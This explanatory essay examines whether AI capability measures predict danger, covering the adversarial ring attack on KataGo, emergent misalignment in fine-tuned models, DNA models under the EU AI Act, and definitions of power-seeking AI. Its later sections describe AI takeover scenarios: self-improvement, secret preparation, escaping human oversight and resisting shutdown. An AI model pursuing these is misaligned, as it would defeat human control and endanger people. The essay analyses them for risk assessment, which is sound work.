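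Test results support part of the claim. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that models' rankings had a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds and 0.79 between tests of the same kind, where 1 means identical rankings. A model that does well in one field therefore usually does well in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates the data and that a smaller pattern remains. However, these figures describe models' general level, which is closer to an average than to a minimum, and they don't show that general ability rises before a dangerous skill does. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialized model can score low on Epoch's combined index but be very capable in its own field.

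Abilities may also be becoming less correlated across models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed models' scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single general factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. In people, such a factor typically explains 40–60%. If this trend is real, general ability has become a poorer guide to any particular skill. But the later figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer treats the pattern as provisional. The tests had also become easy for the best models, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain.

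The events of 2026 are a more direct test of whether these measures warn of risk. Morris and colleagues published their paper on 27 January, ten weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their own example would have counted as a warning, since Gemini's weaker score had just risen by about one and a half standard deviations. But the lowest score in the AGI score's profile gave no warning. It was zero in both 2023 and 2025 because neither model could store memories, although nearly everything else had improved. ARC-AGI-3 gave no warning either. Scores there stayed near zero that spring even for GPT-5.5, which the UK institute found comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws (Willison, 2026).

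These results disagree because a floor depends on which tests the assessor includes. Adding one test that every model fails brings the floor close to zero, and dropping that test can raise it sharply. The floor would be more informative if it covered only the abilities that a particular harm requires, excluding those an accomplice or software could supply. Mythos Preview's general level rose together with its hacking ability, but outsiders saw both rises in the same model, so the first gave them no time to prepare for the second.

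Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor. They also recommend tracking separate abilities over time to see which are growing fastest. The UK institute was already doing this for hacking, and before Mythos Preview appeared it had found that the growth was speeding up.

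## Go programs, fine-tuned models and generalization that people do not expect

The UK institute tested hacking directly, but even a direct test covers only some of the situations a system may meet. To predict what the system will do in the others, an assessor has to assume something about how it generalizes, and most people assume it generalizes roughly as they do. This assumption has failed in experiments on a Go program, on people's expectations of language models, and on models trained to write faulty code.

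### The ring attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's "liberties", and counting them is one of the first things a beginner learns.

KataGo, a free program that learned Go by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's inner workings.

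The first adversary won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to end the game early in a position that favoured the adversary under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

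KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

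The adversary is otherwise bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. For comparison, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needed a two-stone head start and extra time to make an official 2026 match against KataGo roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). *Beyond the Board*, a later summary by researchers behind the attack, says amateurs can also beat these programs with ring patterns.

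Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against programs this strong. People playing the adversary's strategy themselves have beaten both programs and several others.

### Why the weakness survived repairs

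KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points of the board, one step at a time. It could therefore count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, which works for a line or a branching shape. On a ring, the total can keep circling, so the network may count the same liberties several times. When Wu edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight unchanged, the misjudgement disappeared.

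Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a better method would have improved KataGo's results in training very little. A person who understands capture can apply the rule to a ring without having seen one before, because the rule is the same for every shape. KataGo had apparently learned a different rule that gave the right answer in nearly all positions.

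From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but began to win again after more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. One trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often new or retrained adversaries won with a ring attack.

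| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board* reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the version that the arms race produced, using less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. The new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

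But training against one attack did not protect KataGo from a different one. One adversary found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, without using rings. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move.

The vision transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that concerns the type of network. This makes the rarity of rings in self-play a more likely cause. Wu later put more weight on this cause, writing in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that ring fights come in an enormous number of forms and that what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough.

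A more recent repair looks promising but was tested under easier conditions. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network and cut the attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang's team had recorded, so no adversary could adapt to the new network. KataGo gained transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. No published result appears to show whether the ring attack still works on these networks, and stronger play alone is no reason to think it has stopped working.

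### What people infer from one answer

Experts had years of KataGo's games to judge it by, but users of a language model often decide what to trust it with after seeing a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference, which they call the "human generalization function".

They give an example of how a more capable model can serve its users worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user works out the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, but concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The first model gets everything right, and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

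Vafa and colleagues surveyed people online to measure their real expectations. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds.

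They then trained a small language model to predict people's estimates, and used the predictions to score eight larger models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the probability of a correct answer that people would expect. The number α is how much more weight a wrong answer gets than a right one. With E for the average over pairs of questions, the score is:

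$$\text{score} = \frac{E\left[\,y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{E\left[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,\right]}$$

A higher score means that people's expectations fit the model better. A higher α means more caution. Someone with α = 1 relies on a model when its answer seems at least 50% likely to be right, while someone with α = 99 requires at least 99%.

| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
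|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when right and wrong answers counted equally and the worst when wrong answers carried the heaviest penalty. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

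The reversal is real but small. When α is 99, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. On average, people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Dividing by the weights also removes the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore shows that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but not that its users would run into more of them.

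Vafa and colleagues were concerned with people who trust a model too much, as when it gives unsound medical advice. Anyone assessing a danger such as hacking would also need to give more weight to the opposite error, which is underestimating what the model can do. The survey suggests that people are prone to this error too. They were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a failure on an easy question tended to make them doubt the model on hard ones. In the spring of 2026, an assessor who reasoned this way could have watched Claude Opus 4.7 fail to work out a simple painting game and decided that it was no threat to a company's network.

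### Insecure code and harmful advice

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior more broadly than people expect. Developers often "fine-tune" a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Betley and colleagues (2025, published in Nature in 2026) found that models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws went on to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

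*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that Betley's team also ran. They fine-tuned models on nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the harmful behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The models must therefore have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* proposes that fine-tuning brings out a "persona", or character, that the model could already adopt. As a model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. Harmful training data from four unrelated fields involved the same small set of activation patterns, which were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never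 been fine-tuned produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time, and adding them more strongly had a larger effect.

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the same patterns could both prevent the behaviour and produce it. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a user would see a harmful answer, since they depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose. A more worrying finding for developers is that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad effect worse. Editing the model's weights afterwards did not remove the disposition.

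Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task worsened its answers to a broad range of questions, some much more than others. They tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but did not find a convincing one. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question after fine-tuning from its activations on that question beforehand. An assessor could use this to decide which questions to test first, but only among questions that someone has already thought of.

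A person who spent a week writing faulty code for money would not normally start giving strangers dangerous advice. Yet if the persona explanation is right, the model generalized in a very human way. People often infer a bad character from a bad act, and a model trained on human writing can easily learn that the two go together. A system can therefore learn human concepts and still behave in ways people don't expect, because fine-tuning can change which character it plays when its developers think they are only teaching it a task.

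### From tested to untested situations

A test result supports a conclusion about an untested situation only if the system generalizes in the way the assessor assumes. More testing of the same kind may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. Suppose vulnerable rings appear in one ordinary Go game in a thousand. Someone who watches 1,000 games has a 37% chance of never seeing one. About five of 5,000 games would contain one, and KataGo could lose all five and still win 99.9% of the time. But an opponent who knows about rings can try to create one in every game.

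Fine-tuned models present a different difficulty, because a developer's thorough tests of a model may no longer apply after a customer fine-tunes it on a few thousand new examples. Repeating only the tests related to the new task would not help, since the harm shows up elsewhere. Tests of ability could also miss the change, because a model can be as good at chemistry or programming as before and differ only in how it tends to use those skills.

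Hidden weaknesses can make a strong system beatable, which is a reason for some optimism about loss of control. If a highly capable AI tried to escape human oversight, its opponents might only need to find a weakness like KataGo's, rather than match the AI's general ability. But KataGo's attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats. The developer of an escaped model would probably have a copy to practise on, but other defenders might not. The escaped model might also change its behaviour after the first attack.

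These weaknesses are dangerous when people rely on the system. Wang and colleagues say that similar failures could be disastrous in automated trading and self-driving vehicles. A rival with a copy of the invented grain trader might, after a few months of practice, find a sequence of orders that made it sell a country's wheat reserve for almost nothing. The owner could not have foreseen this from its forty-year record of success. Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one weakness that works.

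Hidden strengths lead people to make the opposite mistake and treat a dangerous system as harmless because it looks weak. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against picturing AI progress as movement along a single line. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. On this view, GPT-5.5's near-zero score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was compatible with its skill at hacking, and an assessor could not have inferred either from the other.

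Assessors can search for failures instead of sampling ordinary cases, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained a program to find them. This takes a lot of resources, and it can reveal a weakness but can't show that none remain. It also works best where a computer can judge the outcome, as in Go, and nobody has an equally clear rule for deciding when a chatbot's advice has done harm.

### Mitchell's warning and the replies to it

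In a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that any internal models of the world AI systems have are unlike ours, and that the usual AI tests cannot reveal what those models are. A benchmark normally measures how many answers are correct, not how the system reached them. Mitchell gives the example of a network that accurately identified cancerous skin lesions in photographs, partly by detecting the rulers that doctors had often placed next to malignant ones.

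Mitchell also shares Chollet's objection to tests that assume less prior knowledge than a machine has. A bar exam may predict how a law graduate will perform but little about how a language model will. She wants AI researchers to adopt the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, because psychologists can't assume those minds work like an adult human's either.

Mitchell's essay is mostly about tests that make AI look better than it is. She points out that a job requires people to connect tasks and adapt to change, which a benchmark of separate tasks doesn't measure. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with high scores can replace an accountant, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can do harm, because an accountant has to be right nearly every time and a hacker can often try again. Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK institute's simulated company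 network in only three of its first ten attempts, but a real attacker might need to succeed only once. Six weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Hacking benchmarks had been a better warning of it than general puzzles had.

One reply to Mitchell is that people generalize oddly too. Beger and colleagues found that people solving grid puzzles sometimes reach the right answer by a mistaken rule. Wu notes that some fights in Go are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. The test of KataGo may also have been unfair, since nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a grandmaster. Participants in *Go has been un-solved* imagined doing this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and one expected it to reveal flaws in his play, but not flaws that a weak player could exploit. That seems right. All strong players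 make mistakes, and KataGo's is strange because a beginner can learn to avoid it.

People are also familiar with the odd ways other people generalize. Teachers know which mistakes children make in subtraction, and swindlers know which offers tempt greedy people. Institutions have therefore had centuries to build checks against these errors, but assessors have had only a few years with language models, which developers replace every few months.

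Another reply is that the problem will shrink as models improve, and there is some evidence for this. Vafa and colleagues found that larger models fitted people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Mitchell, by contrast, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Astra's results make that general claim harder to defend, at least for small games with fixed rules.

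But a system can learn as quickly as a person and still learn something different. KataGo was far stronger than any human player when it lost to the ring attack, and it lost even when it examined ten million positions per move. GPT-4 was the best model of its generation, yet its high-stakes mistakes were the hardest to foresee. Vafa and colleagues suggest repeating their survey as people become more familiar with language models. If the optimists are right, newer models should score best at the 99% threshold as well as at 50%.

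## DNA models and the European Union's test of generality

KataGo and GPT-4 do things that people also do, so we can compare them with a person. Evo 2, a model that reads and writes only DNA, has almost no human-relative generality. It can't understand sentences or pictures, and it would score close to zero on the ten abilities in the AGI score. Yet in 2025, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to design working viruses. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules only to AI models that are general enough, which Evo 2 probably isn't.

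### What DNA models predict

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next nucleotide in a sequence, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and learned from more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides from every major branch of life.

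Predicting DNA is useful because organisms with badly broken genes tend to leave no descendants, so the sequences that survive contain evidence about what works. If nearly every species has a G at a certain point in a gene, the model will give a T there a very low probability, which is a sign that replacing the G with a T would do damage. The model can also generate new DNA by predicting one nucleotide after another.

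In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the Evo models to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They released their first results in September 2025 and published the work in *Science* the following August. They made and tested nearly 300 designs (285, according to ScienceBlog), and 16 produced working viruses. One shared only about 93% of its sequence with known natural genomes, which would make it a new species by some guidelines. A mixture containing the 16 designed phages also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural phage, while a mixture of natural relatives could not.

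A single mutation can disable a genome, so 16 successes suggest that the models had learned a good deal about how genes work together. But King and colleagues started from a natural phage that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for decades. They expect larger genomes to be harder to design and build.

As a precaution, the team worked with phages that infect a harmless strain of bacteria, at the biosafety level that such experiments require. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of the training data. When someone prompted Evo 2 for viruses that infect people, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. This protection may not last, because anyone can download Evo 2. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that further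 training can partly restore abilities that developers filtered out.

### What reviewers concluded

The early reviews were fairly reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no immediate risk from the language models or biological tools of the time, but described much of the research as speculative or methodologically immature. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a review for the US government, concluded that AI tools could redesign toxins, though the harm would probably be local. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train one to do so. The committee also considered physically producing the virus a major bottleneck. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* similarly says that the value and risks of an AI-generated design are only predictions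 until someone makes and tests it.

The National Academies also proposed "if-then" rules that would prompt a new assessment when AI gained a specified ability. One called for assessing the risk of biological weapons if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The phage experiment met this condition only in part. It produced new viruses that could replicate, but the results were hardly predictable because about 17 in 18 designs failed, although a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs needs only one to work.

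The research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, later assessed tools one by one in their *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Of 57 leading tools, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed a closer look. These proportions don't apply to biological tools in general, because the index covers only the most advanced of more than 1,100. The ratings also reflect the potential for misuse, not the chance that anyone will try. By August 2026, RAND was recommending nine measures, including controls on biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

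### Generality as a legal gate

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts special duties on developers of "general-purpose" models. The Act does not define generality, but it requires such a model to display "significant generality", be able to do "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and be suitable for building into many other products.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, published a more practical test in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it meets two criteria:

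- Its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The test treats human language as the main sign of breadth, though it doesn't compare a model's performance with a person's.

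The rules exclude a program that only transcribes speech, even if it meets both criteria, but they can cover a model that fails the criteria if it is unusually general. The Commission's examples of excluded models include a chess program and a weather model, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical grain trader would also be excluded, no matter how much it raised the price of bread.

Developers have further duties if a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A model enters this class if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's list of things to consider when doing so even mentions biological sequences.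 But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a model that is dangerous but narrow never reaches this second test. (AI companies' own safety frameworks usually set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities instead.)

### Whether Evo 2 is inside

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each item of data. For the largest version of Evo 2, that gives:

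$$6 \times (4.0 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Requirement | Does Evo 2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Yes, with about 22 times as much |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | Only if DNA counts as language |
| If not, exceptional generality | Arguable within biology |
| Supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity | Doubtful, since it is a free research model |
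| More than 10²⁵ FLOP, for presumed systemic risk | No, about a fifth of that |

Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, thinks DNA could count as language, and points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the guidelines never require the language to be human. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), want the Act to cover biological models but conclude that the guidelines exclude them. They note that the Commission excludes even a music generator that sings lyrics if it can do little else, so a model with no human words is unlikely to qualify. Their reading is more natural, given the Commission's reasons for choosing language.

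Breadth is a better argument for including Evo 2. A recital in the Act (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret it) would treat models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from large amounts of unlabelled data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* also lists it among general-purpose models, alongside leading language models. The Commission's guidelines, however, probably exclude Evo 2. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act until the Court does so.

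ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a clearer case of a commercial product. Hopkins puts the training compute of its largest version at 10²⁴ FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues give about the same figure for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but this must be a mistake, because for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion items of data, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for one pass through the data. The smallest version, which is the hardest to control, would therefore fail the computing criterion as well as the language one.

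Classifying Evo 2 as a general-purpose model would achieve little by itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free, open models are exempt from most of the ordinary duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but neither would stop anyone from making a dangerous virus. The developer would have to look for that danger only if the model were designated as posing systemic risk.

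The rules had not changed by the summer of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists new Commission guidelines on other subjects up to July but no replacement for those on general-purpose models. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break the rules, which makes it more important which developers the rules cover.

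Other European laws don't yet fill the gap. Qureshi and colleagues report that EU export controls cover some biotechnology but not biological AI models, and that a proposed Biotech Act is still at an early stage. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders, which the National Academies considered an important checkpoint. They can screen a sequence however the customer designed it, but AI tools can redesign some toxins in ways that may evade the checks. Campaigners were still calling for mandatory screening in June 2026.

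### For and against the gate

The Commission regulates general-purpose models mainly because other companies build them into many products. A flaw in such a model spreads to all of those products, and the companies need information from the developer to deal with it. General models also have more users. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described, several experts worried that language models give more people, including malicious ones, access to biological knowledge.

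A law also needs a boundary that developers can check. They can estimate a model's training computation before they start, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model will be in biology. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect guide to generality, but the alternative might be for experts to assess hundreds of tools individually. Many of these tools help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, and 29 of the 57 advanced tools in RAND's index received neither a Red nor an Amber rating.

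The case against the generality test is that one dangerous ability can be enough to make a model dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities. According to the article, the first risks to society as a whole are likely to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. It concedes that loss of control depends on AGI, except when people hand over control voluntarily. Hopkins adds that language models mainly make attacks more likely, while biological models could make each attack far worse. The law therefore covers the risk of more frequent attacks better than the risk of more severe ones.

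The arguments for the generality test justify the Act's ordinary duties better than its systemic-risk duties. The need to document a model for other companies depends on how many of them will use it, but the model's potential to help cause an epidemic depends on what it can do in biology, even if it can't write a letter. Because the Act uses the same test for both sets of duties, a sensible condition for requiring documentation is also a condition for requiring safety testing.

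Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality", or revise its guidelines. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, or they could use export and biotechnology laws instead. The first two would be quicker, but they would help only with models that are broad within biology and would not cover a tool that made a single dangerous prediction very well. An amendment would remove that problem, though lawmakers would still need a workable way to identify which narrow models are dangerous. RAND's index shows that experts can attempt this, but they have to keep the index up to date, and RAND is now building a system to do so continuously.

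### Whether a narrow tool needs a skilled user

Defenders of the generality test can reply that a DNA model does nothing on its own. In the phage experiment, people chose the goal and the template, judged the designs, and made and tested the viruses. On this view, the danger depends on both the model and its user, and few users are skilled enough to cause harm. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but did not measure this. They acknowledge that their scheme treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step.

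A general AI agent might supply some of the missing skill. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading language models at RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The agents could also operate two specialized tools, one of them ESM3, on simplified tasks, but most could not do so consistently and often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

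These results weaken the claim that a narrow tool needs a skilled user, but they don't refute it. They show that the skill of finding and running the software is becoming easier to replace. However, the agents did no laboratory work, and their tasks were too simplified to show whether a beginner could design anything harmful. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because a combination may have abilities that neither has alone.

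If the danger comes from combining a DNA model with a general-purpose model, regulating the general-purpose model addresses only part of it. The European Commission considers AI agents covered by the Act's existing rules, and an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. Leading models that developers keep on their own servers often refused Lee and colleagues' riskier requests, so a beginner who depended on one might be unable to continue. Refusals offer less protection when a user can download and modify the general-purpose model, and none against a trained biologist who has access to a laboratory and can run a DNA model without an agent's help.

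## Definitions of dangerous AI based on power

Under the EU's AI Act, a model must be general-purpose before the Commission can treat it as a systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Several researchers have defined dangerous AI without requiring it to be general-purpose. Some of their definitions are based on the kinds of work through which people gain power, and others on a system's effects on the world. None requires a system to do everything people can do, but they differ on how to classify a system that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

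### Abilities that bring power

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

- Intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
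- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control.
- Hacking, for stealing money and computers, and also for escaping.
- Technology research, for creating weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if it is substantially better at a kind of work than the rest of civilization combined. A model that hacks better than any person does not qualify if the world's security engineers, using their own AI tools, can together outdo it. His list of superpowers therefore leaves out most misuse, since a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital only needs a model that can get past that hospital's defences.

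Bostrom did not require a dangerous AI to have broad abilities. He expected AI systems to differ greatly in their skills and thought one narrow skill could produce others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research but very bad with people might build itself social skills. An AI with uneven skills could therefore be dangerous if it excelled at one of the six abilities, especially intelligence amplification. The guide outlines a takeover that begins when an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It acquires the superpowers it lacks, prepares in secret and then acts openly.

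Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower threshold. He defines a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The systems that worry him also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably well what would follow from gaining or losing power. A strategically aware system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, how events would unfold if it resisted a shutdown. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only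 the board.

Carlsmith does not think a system needs to be an AGI to have these properties. He also objects to the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI", because it confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. Chollet separates these two abilities in order to measure learning. Advanced capability, as Carlsmith defines it, depends only on performance, so a system could qualify even if it needed a million times more practice than a person.

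The two other conditions exclude many systems. The hypothetical grain trader outperforms everyone at a business task, but it does not model the possibility that someone could switch it off, so it falls outside the definition however much it raises the price of bread. A DNA model also falls outside it, because it does not plan. Carlsmith excludes such systems deliberately. He accepts that they could do a lot of harm, but he expects people to contain that harm, because a system that does not seek power will not resist them. He gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

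An agent that hacked better than the best human hackers could satisfy all three conditions and still fail at most other things. Carlsmith warns that some systems meeting his definition would not be very threatening, because he preferred a definition that includes too many systems to one that includes too few. He knows of no threshold of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

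### Effects on the world

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define a dangerous kind of AI technology, which they call "prepotent", by two conditions. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try.

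Critch and Krueger expect that most prepotent technologies would kill us unless their makers took great care, though one might in principle be harmless. Most large changes to the Earth would be worse for people than for machines, because people need particular temperatures, air, water and food, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars.

They avoid the term "superintelligence", which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because a system could threaten human survival without many of those abilities. They suggest three abilities that might each be enough: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or persuading nations to give up control of what they own. They compare a system with the second ability to a virus that kills a large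 animal. The virus only has to solve one specialized problem, getting past the immune system, and doesn't need to be more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense.

This definition includes uneven systems more readily than Carlsmith's does, because it doesn't require planning or awareness. It also covers groups, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate. But it leaves out every disaster that people could eventually stop. For example, it would exclude an epidemic in which an AI-designed virus killed fifty million people before a vaccine ended it.

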